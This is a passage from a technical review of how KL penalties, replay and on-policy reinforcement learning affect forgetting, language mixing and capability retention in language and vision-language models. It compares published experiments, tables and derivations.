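| Arithmetic reasoning | 51.0% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Textbook questions | 60.1% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Questions about images | 47.5% | 55.3% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| MathVerse | 35.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% | 40.1% |

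The middle four rows are parts of MathVista. In three of them, the models trained with the usual penalty and with no penalty score less than a point apart. In the fourth, statistical reasoning, they differ by 8.7 points, and the model trained with the usual penalty scored lower than it did before training. If the penalty restrained reasoning in general, it should have affected arithmetic too, so the overall gap of 3.6 points may come from something more specific, such as how the model reads charts.

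The table's 66.1% for the variable penalty is also the peak that Hong and colleagues report for that run during training, so the table probably compares each run at its best. Comparing the runs at their peaks rather than at the last step favours the run without a penalty, whose score rose quickly and then declined.

The variable penalty beat having no penalty on MathVista overall. A KL penalty can therefore be compatible with better reasoning if it is weak where the model most needs to change. The final version of the method, which also discourages long wrong answers, raised the model's score on the general test MMStar from 54.1% to 61.3%. Some of that improvement may come from the training questions, which included general image tasks as well as maths.

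Hong and colleagues' explanation for the late decline, forgetting, is less certain than the decline itself. Unstable training could also have caused it, and they found that scores fluctuated more without the penalty. Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with the penalty restored would show whether the penalty could still prevent the decline, but not whether forgetting or instability caused it.

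### A collapse that a tiny penalty prevented

Liao and colleagues used a much smaller coefficient. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, another vision-language model, to answer questions about distances, directions and object sizes in videos of rooms. They updated only a small set of added weights and sampled 14 answers per question.

The reward for following the required format collapsed during training with β = 0 but not with β = 0.0001. The paper shows this in a graph of the format reward for the two settings, but does not report final accuracy for the run without a penalty. It also does not mention repeating the comparison, so the collapse could have been due to chance.

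It is surprising that such a small coefficient could make a difference, and they suggest only that visual-spatial problems may be special in some way. One possible mechanism is that when all 14 answers are wrong and break the format, only the KL term contributes to the gradient, and it pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so even a very weak pull can produce steps of ordinary size once the KL term is the only contributor.

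If this is right, a tiny penalty helps the model recover from failure but does little to keep it close to the reference model during normal learning. A penalty with β = 0.0001 could then prevent a collapse without preventing gradual drift. Comparing the KL divergence in healthy runs with and without the penalty would test this.

The best version of Qwen2-VL-2B was trained to answer without reasoning first and had no format reward. Training raised its score on a test of visual-spatial questions from 23.3% to 35.4%. Liao and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 for this version too, and the graph of format rewards can't show whether it would have collapsed without the penalty.

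### Almost no difference on written maths

Han and colleagues removed the KL penalty from three versions of GRPO and found no consistent effect on length. Removing it changed accuracy even less. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps, with 128 questions per step, on a mixture of school and competition maths.

| Reward | Accuracy at β = 0.001 | Accuracy at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 53.4% | 54.0% |
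| With a bonus for brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| With the self-aligned reward | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The untrained model averaged 41.5% on five maths tests. Training raised the average by 11 to 13 points. Removing the KL penalty changed the average by less than one point, and the score on any single test by at most about two. Han and colleagues observe that training remained stable without the penalty.

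The theory of the KL objective predicts a result like this. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, a paper discussed below, works out how often a model would be right at the optimum if it could set the probability of every output separately. If the reference model is right with probability $q$, the usual penalty gives

$$Z^*=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

For $q$ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's accuracy is 99.997%. It falls to 96.2% if the KL divergence is taken in the other direction, which is closer to what GRPO does in practice. At β = 0.001, even with that direction, the optimum is less than a tenth of a percentage point below 100%. Real models fall far short of 100% for other reasons, so we shouldn't expect removing such a weak penalty to raise accuracy noticeably.

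### Why the results differ

The results for maths conflict less than they first appear. Hong et al. and Han et al. both found that models trained with an ordinary correctness reward were slightly or moderately more accurate without the KL penalty. Hong et al. may have seen a larger gap because they used a larger KL coefficient (β). Shah et al., who varied β over a wider range, also found that accuracy fell as β rose.

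Differences in what the researchers measured explain more of the disagreement. Han and colleagues compared β = 0.001 with β = 0 only on maths, the subject of the training, so they could not have seen the losses on general tests that Hong and colleagues found. Liao and colleagues tracked whether the model kept to a format, and a model can stop doing so for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability.

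The starting models also had different abilities that training could damage. Han and colleagues began with a base model, and Hong and colleagues with an instruction-tuned model that could already answer many kinds of question about images. Training a vision-language model on maths may also make its answers depend less on the image, which cannot happen in a text-only model.

The published details don't show whether run length explains the later decline in the multimodal experiment. Han and colleagues used 64,000 questions, counting repeats, which is about three passes through their training data. Hong and colleagues had 20,000 questions and don't state the number of passes, so their run may have been shorter. Both runs were probably much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. A 500-step experiment can't rule out a decline that begins after several thousand steps.

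A single experiment could separate these explanations by training a text model and a vision-language model at several values of β, continuing well past the point where accuracy levels off, and testing both models throughout on the trained subject and on unrelated ones. No published comparison described here does all of this.

### Lost perception and the replay of general data

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that a KL penalty calculated on the training prompts protects other abilities only indirectly. They propose training on some general data as well.

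In a first comparison of open vision-language reasoning models with the models they came from, the reasoning versions of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL generally did worse on tests of perception and of robustness to distorted images. They were also reported to be less faithful. The comparison includes models trained on worked chains of thought as well as models trained by reinforcement learning, so weak anchoring can't be the only cause.

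MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, was an exception and stayed close to the model it came from. Its developers trained it on a mixture of tasks beyond maths and reasoning. Phan and colleagues suspect this preserved its other abilities, although the developers did not disclose exactly how they balanced the mixture.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only rewards for reasoning. Its perception score fell by 7%, and it dropped behind the original model after about 100 iterations. The score rose by 2% when they used their method, RECAP, which mixes general data into the training, such as tasks in which the model must locate an object in an image.

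RECAP also adjusts the weight of each objective as training proceeds. For each one, it compares the average loss over a recent window, $\mu$, with the average over the window before it, $\tilde\mu$. It then calculates

$$s=\frac{\tilde\mu}{\mu}+\frac{\sigma}{\mu+\tilde\mu},$$

where σ measures how much the loss has fluctuated. The first term is large when the loss has recently fallen, and the second is large when it is unstable. The weight of each objective is proportional to $e^{s/T}$, with $T$ = 5 by default. An objective that has stopped improving and doesn't fluctuate has a score of 1, so its weight shrinks relative to the others.

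This adjustment changes the weights only slightly. If one objective's loss has halved between windows, another's has stayed constant, and neither fluctuates much within a window, their scores are about 2 and 1. The first then gets only 22% more weight. Most of the protection therefore probably comes from including general data at all, rather than from the precise weights.

Replay can improve an ability as well as preserve it, because the model keeps receiving rewards or examples for it. However, a developer has to know which abilities matter and find data for each. A KL penalty doesn't require this, but when computed on maths prompts it doesn't directly measure whether the model is getting worse at reading images. Phan and colleagues also found that replay shortened the reasoning without making it less accurate.

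Even with the same KL penalty, changing the reward can change how training affects a model's other abilities. Han and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on maths with β = 0.001 and then tested it on 500 logic questions. Its score rose from 66.0% to 67.6% after training with the correctness reward, but fell to about 50% with either of two bonuses for brevity. Their other three models lost at most one percentage point under the same bonuses, so the damage also depended on the starting model.

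### Penalties that leave room for learning

An ordinary KL penalty discourages a model from changing its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, August 2026) proposes a narrower penalty, CoKL, which compares the model with the reference model only on correct answers.

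They start by splitting the divergence into three parts. Let $q$ be the reference model's chance of a correct answer and $Z$ the current model's. A plus sign marks each model's distribution over correct answers, and a minus sign its distribution over wrong ones. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\|Z)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-).$$

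The first part of the KL penalty penalises any change in how often the model is right, including an improvement. The last part penalises changes in the kinds of mistake it makes. CoKL keeps only the divergence between the trained and reference models' distributions over correct answers. At the optimum, the trained model is always right and gives correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the coefficient.

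In the example with two language styles, a model that could adjust every output separately would therefore mix languages in 10.3% of its answers. The usual penalty gives almost the same result when β is small. But with CoKL, a developer could choose a coefficient large enough to influence a real run without lowering the best achievable accuracy. This makes CoKL a promising way to preserve style, although the researchers did not test it for that purpose.

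CoKL was first tested on a small artificial problem with many correct actions, where every probability could be calculated exactly. When the methods were compared at settings that were right about 96% of the time, CoKL preserved more of the correct actions than the ordinary penalties did.

They then trained three Qwen3 models on 50,000 maths problems, and afterwards used reinforcement learning on general chat, with a reward model scoring the answers. This reverses the usual concern about reasoning models, because here learning to chat puts the earlier maths ability at risk.

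In the table, a maths score of 100 means the model kept its full score from the first stage, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained on chat with no KL penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training with no penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
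| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Usual KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

Forward KL measures the divergence from the reference to the current model, so it is large when the model becomes much less likely to give answers that the reference would give. Forward KL preserved maths better than the usual penalty at every size, which agrees with *The Choice of Divergence*.

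The 4-billion-parameter model forgot more maths with the usual penalty than with none. On MATH-500, one of the three maths tests, it scored −685 on this scale, which means it lost nearly eight times as much as it did without a penalty. The scale exaggerates the failure if the loss without a penalty was small. For example, if that loss was one point, the loss with the usual penalty was only about eight. But the model also got worse at chat, so the run probably went wrong in some more general way. The penalty's theoretical optimum gives no reason to expect both abilities to decline.

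Most of CoKL's benefit seems to come from continuing to train on maths during chat training. The researchers collected the reference model's correct answers to maths problems before chat training, then raised the probability of those answers during it. Without this step, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's maths score on the scale fell from 75 to 4. The score fell only to 73 without the correction that stops the penalty from also rewarding a higher rate of correct answers.

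CoKL is therefore similar to the replay that Phan and colleagues recommend. Both methods keep some of the old task in the training data and require developers to choose in advance which abilities to protect. CoKL also needs a way to recognise correct answers, which is easy for maths but hard for tone or readability. Its lead over plain forward KL in maths is at most about two points, so only repeated runs could establish it.

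### The behaviours these experiments measured

None of the comparisons with and without a penalty measured language mixing, the readability of the reasoning, fabrication or abstention. Liao and colleagues measured whether the model followed a fixed format, which is only a small part of following instructions, and Han and colleagues measured length. The SPAR researchers varied the KL coefficient but did not report readability for each value.

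The best evidence that removing the penalty causes harm is therefore about general ability, and it comes mainly from one small vision-language model. That model's loss of image understanding does not show that the same penalty would have kept R1-Zero in one language or made o3's vocabulary normal. A penalty strong enough to preserve an ability that training has stopped exercising may be too weak to prevent language mixing or guessing, which can grow because training rewards them.

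These measurements would take little compute compared with training the models. Researchers who already have checkpoints from runs with and without a penalty could identify the languages used in the reasoning, score instruction following and count refusals of unanswerable questions. They would also need to compare checkpoints of equal accuracy.

### What developers use now

Developers choose the strength of the KL penalty mainly for its effect on performance. DeepSeek reports in its DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that maths can benefit from a weak penalty or none. DeepSeek also corrected an error, which Zhang and colleagues also identified, in how GRPO estimates the KL divergence for answers sampled from an older copy of the model.

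This is a change from DeepSeek-R1, whose first reinforcement learning stage used one small coefficient for all its reasoning tasks. A single published coefficient is no longer enough to describe how strongly a developer keeps a model close to its reference model. Someone comparing the model's behaviour on maths and general writing would need the coefficient for each.

Lambert describes two 2026 models, GLM-5 and Kimi, as trained without a KL penalty. Many research projects also set β to zero, including several of the methods in earlier sections for improving language consistency and instruction following. Their developers rely on the reward to maintain the behaviour they want.

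Some developers change the penalty during training. Hong and colleagues describe MM-Eureka, a project that trained a vision-language model on general reasoning without a KL penalty, then restored the penalty while training on specific domains. They also describe OThink-MR1, which gradually strengthened the penalty. Both schedules constrain the model less early in training and more later, the stage at which Hong and colleagues' own run without a penalty began to decline.

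## Why models can stay close to their starting point without a penalty

A model can finish reinforcement learning close to where it began even if nothing penalises it for moving. Reinforcement learning is a kind of on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written, so an answer it never writes can't be rewarded or become more common. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, somebody else writes the examples, which may look nothing like the model's own answers. On-policy training helps explain why removing a small KL penalty often changed little in the experiments above. But it doesn't always protect a model, and in 2026 researchers found large losses in models that learned several tasks in a row.

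### How learning from its own answers keeps a model nearby

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest in KL to the original model. Their proof covers rewards of 0 and 1.

First, suppose we sample answers from a model $p$ and throw away the wrong ones. The answers that remain follow the model's own distribution restricted to the set $S$ of correct answers, written $p(\cdot\mid S)$. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

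$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. Filtering therefore produces the always-correct distribution nearest to the model.

Next, a training update moves the model towards this filtered distribution. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}R(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\pi(S)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid S)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

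Apart from the factor $\pi(S)$, this is the gradient for imitating the model's own correct answers.

Finally, training alternates between filtering and imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these steps converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes that the possible models form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient set), that at least one of them is always correct, and that each round of imitation is nearly complete. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the same result in a real run.

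In the version of the two-style example where training can adjust every output separately, the always-correct model nearest to the reference mixes languages 10.3% of the time. Its divergence is log(1/0.602), or 0.51, because 60.2% of the reference's outputs are correct. Only 6.2% are correct and mix languages, so a model that is always correct and always mixes has a divergence of log(1/0.062), or 2.78. By this argument, mixing should therefore stay near 10% even without a penalty.

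Lochab and colleagues, who analyse GRPO, predict instead that the more common style takes over and mixing fades. The two predictions probably differ because Lochab and colleagues follow many small updates, whereas the proof assumes that the model almost finishes imitating one set of filtered answers before it samples the next. The two outcomes differ little in distance from the starting model, since a model that is always correct and never mixes has a divergence of 0.62.

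Neither analysis helps when mixing raises the reward, as it does if the model can choose only between the two styles. On-policy training favours nearby solutions among those with equal rewards, but it doesn't hold back a change that raises the reward.

### Distance and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts, with maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry solutions by GPT-4o. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated tests, including IFEval and TruthfulQA, and in the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

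Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal success on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests hardly changed as the new skill improved, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell. The fall was steepest for maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a tiny network. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then trained it on the digit task alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. In one supervised version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. If a network had spread its answers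 equally over the five even digits, it would have to move by log 5, or about 1.6, to answer 0 every time, and it would be no more accurate.

Runs from both methods fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digit task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for changes in the weights, depending on the measure, and 52% to 55% for changes in the activations. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

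Reinforcement learning might protect old abilities in some other way and also happen to produce small divergences, which could explain a correlation like this. To test this, researchers calculated, for each picture, the always-correct distribution of labels nearest to the starting network's and used it for supervised training. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. In this small setting, the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm that teaches it. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting.

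### The KL penalty or the model's own data?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KL penalty accounts for the advantage of reinforcement learning. They used four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each run, they trained a model on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two sets of safety prompts. A larger Llama model wrote the supervised examples. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

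| Trained task and model | Gain, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss, supervised | Loss, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

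Supervised training on Countdown also cut the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests chat responses, from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0%.

The GRPO runs in the table used a KL coefficient of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the models retained their abilities and the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same for every combination of model and task except Llama on IFEval. That combination also had GRPO's largest losses with the penalty, so a penalty may matter more when training already puts other abilities at risk.

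Chen and colleagues also report a result that Shenfeld and colleagues' account does not easily explain. They sampled five answers per question from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them. These answers come from the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, which should be the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Yet after this training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Its KL divergence from the original model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. The model may have overfitted to the few fixed answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. The training data apparently has to be regenerated as the model changes, but not at every step.

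Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9, but lost 14.0 points after fine-tuning on its own initial answers to MMLU, with a divergence of only 3.0. Comparing KL across tasks is risky because longer answers can accumulate more of it, but *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result with another measure of distance. Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on the student's own outputs, moved a small model equally far, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after fine-tuning and 95% after distillation.

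### The two-mode example

Chen and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning forgets less by picturing a model's behaviour as two humps of probability on a line. The larger hump, near −3, holds 75% of the probability and represents existing abilities. The smaller hump, at 0.5, represents the model's first attempts at a new task. The ideal answers to that task form a hump at 3.5.

Supervised training draws samples from the hump at 3.5 and makes the model cover them. The model first stretches its small hump, then moves probability out of the large one. Reinforcement learning draws samples from the model itself and gradually slides the small hump towards 3.5, leaving the large one almost unchanged. By the time the supervised model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old abilities.

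The result reverses if the model starts with a single hump, because it can then reach the new task only by moving or stretching the hump that holds its existing abilities. For the same gain, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the old overlap and supervised training lost 0.64. Reinforcement learning began to forget even with two humps when Chen and colleagues placed the new task 4 to 6 units from the small hump instead of 3.

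The example treats reinforcement learning as minimising the KL divergence from the model to the reweighted reference distribution. That equivalence holds only when β is above zero, so the example can't fully explain why GRPO did as well without a penalty.

### A penalty that covers only the training prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. Their main point, which Phan and colleagues also make, is that a penalty calculated on the current task's prompts does not necessarily protect behaviour on other prompts.

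Near the starting point, and ignoring interactions between weights, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change in weight $k$ and $F_k$ measures how sensitive the outputs on those prompts are to that weight. As an invented example, take a weight with a sensitivity of 0.01 on maths problems and 1 on requests to write a letter. Changing it by 1 adds 0.005 to the divergence on maths and 0.5 to the divergence on letters. In a run on maths with β = 0.04, the penalty for this change is 0.0002, far too small to prevent it.

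Luo and colleagues prove that the divergence on the old prompts does limit forgetting. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the model just after it learned an old task, $\pi$ the model after later training, and $\eta$ the average reward on the old task. Then

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

$B$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on answers the old model writes to the old task's prompts. In words, if the model still predicts nearly the same next tokens on the old prompts, its performance there can't have changed much.

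The bound is very loose for long answers. With $B$ = 1 and $H$ = 2,048, the output length limit used in training, $\bar D$ must be below about 0.00001 to guarantee a change of at most 10 points. When $\bar D$ is 0.001, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any change. A large divergence on old prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything. A penalty on current prompts can still help when the old and new prompts are similar.

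The same problem can arise within a single training set. Once a model answers a question correctly every time, the question contributes no reward gradient, but *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) points out that updates on other questions can still change the model's answers to it. A KL penalty would pull the model back whenever the question came up again, but without one, nothing corrects the change until the model starts getting the question wrong. The paper brings mastered questions back for review and finds that earlier reviews preserve more.

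### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, on medical images, route finding, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts, in that order. They chose recent datasets that were unfamiliar to the models, because models might retain older ones just from having seen similar material in pretraining. The table gives average accuracy on each task right after training on it and at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses the probability of whole answers and has no KL penalty. CPO is the remedy Luo and colleagues propose.

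| Model and method | Just after training | At the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, supervised | 57.5% | 35.3% | 22.2 |
| 2B, GRPO without penalty | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 14.8 |
| 2B, CPO | 65.3% | 53.8% | 11.5 |
| 4B, supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO without penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
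| 4B, GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| 4B, CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, as expected from the earlier work, but the forgetting was substantial. After GRPO without a penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.3% on route finding, down from 20.8% before training. The supervised models learned from answers without reasoning, so the two methods are not fully comparable.

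The 4-billion-parameter model also got worse at some abilities it had before the training sequence. After GRPO without a penalty, its average across eleven results on outside tests fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. Its score on photographs of everyday scenes fell from 68.2% to 47.6%, while one of its maths scores rose from 56.9% to 65.1%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes models learn less, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Both models lost several points less with the penalty, only partly because they had gained less. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 33% of its gains with the penalty and 43% without it. For the larger model, the shares were 27% and 44%. With the penalty, the larger model finished 3.7 points higher and the smaller one 2.0 points lower, because the penalty reduced the smaller model's learning much more. The researchers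 don't report how the models trained with the penalty did on the outside tests, where, by their argument, the penalty should help least.

CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) anchors weights instead of outputs. The sensitivities $F_k$ show which weights to hold still, but calculating them requires data from the old task. Luo and colleagues assume that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are usually the sensitive ones. After each task they add the top 2.5% in each part of the network (10% for the smallest model) to a protected set $S$, and in later tasks they add this term to the loss:

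$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the current value of a weight, $\tilde\theta_k$ its value after the previous task, and λ is 100. The choice of weights matters, since protecting random ones in the 4-billion-parameter model gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as with GSPO alone. Penalising squared changes instead of absolute ones gave 57.4%, because many small changes could still add up.

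CPO nearly eliminated the loss in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but only reduced it from 14.8 to 11.5 points in the smallest model. The 4-billion-parameter model improved its average on the outside tests to 64.3% but still lost 19 points on everyday photographs.

### What β does and doesn't reveal about drift

A published KL coefficient of zero is weak evidence of how far a model has moved. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in any of their language-model runs and found small divergences. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compared DAPO runs that trained only a small set of added weights. Two alternative ways of initialising those weights led to larger KL divergences than the standard way, and to a collapse in reward. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference between these runs.

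A positive coefficient does not guarantee stability either. Luo and colleagues' models still lost 6.5 points at β = 0.04. Before attributing a behaviour to weak anchoring, we would want to know the KL divergence itself, both on the training prompts and on prompts where the behaviour appears.

Of the behaviours in earlier sections, language mixing and unreadable reasoning occur in answers to the maths problems a model trains on, so the penalty applies to them directly. Refusing unanswerable questions and following a user's formatting rules mostly concern prompts outside the training set, where the penalty protects them only indirectly. For those behaviours, adding relevant prompts to the training set is a more promising remedy than strengthening the penalty on maths.

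On-policy training does little to prevent language collapse, because models such as Llama already reason in English on some of the questions, and training can reinforce this.

### From hundreds of steps to thousands

The evidence that models retain their abilities without a penalty comes mostly from short runs. If their batch sizes count prompts, Chen and colleagues made roughly 190 to 310 updates per run. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for a single pass through the data. Luo and colleagues, who found much more forgetting, trained their two smaller models for 2,700 steps in all. Those runs also changed task four times, so their length may not be the only cause of the forgetting. R1-Zero was trained for much longer, at 10,400 steps.

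*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that each on-policy update has a limited KL divergence from the model just before it, even at β = 0. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly treats clipping as a local substitute for the penalty. Neither limits the total divergence from the starting model. In the local approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so taking 20 times as many equal steps multiplies the divergence by 400 if they all point the same way and by about 20 if their directions are random.

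Zhu and colleagues also compared published models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Three trained only on maths or code had 46% to 54% of their weights unchanged. Two models from ProRL, a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broader mixture, had 38% and 36% unchanged. The supervised fine-tuning that produced their common starting model had left only 2.8% unchanged. Long reinforcement learning therefore changed more weights, but still far fewer than supervised fine-tuning did. This is only weak reassurance, because low numerical precision hides small changes, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predict forgetting poorly.

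Training at the scale of R1-Zero also differs in two ways that probably reduce the protection. R1-Zero started from a base model and had to learn to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which is a much larger change than getting better at multiple-choice questions. In the two-mode example, reinforcement learning causes forgetting when the new task is far away. DeepSeek also made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older model, while Chen and colleagues updated immediately after sampling. Their success with answers refreshed once per pass suggests that a short delay does little harm. The greater distance is a more serious concern, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues tested anything comparable in a language model.
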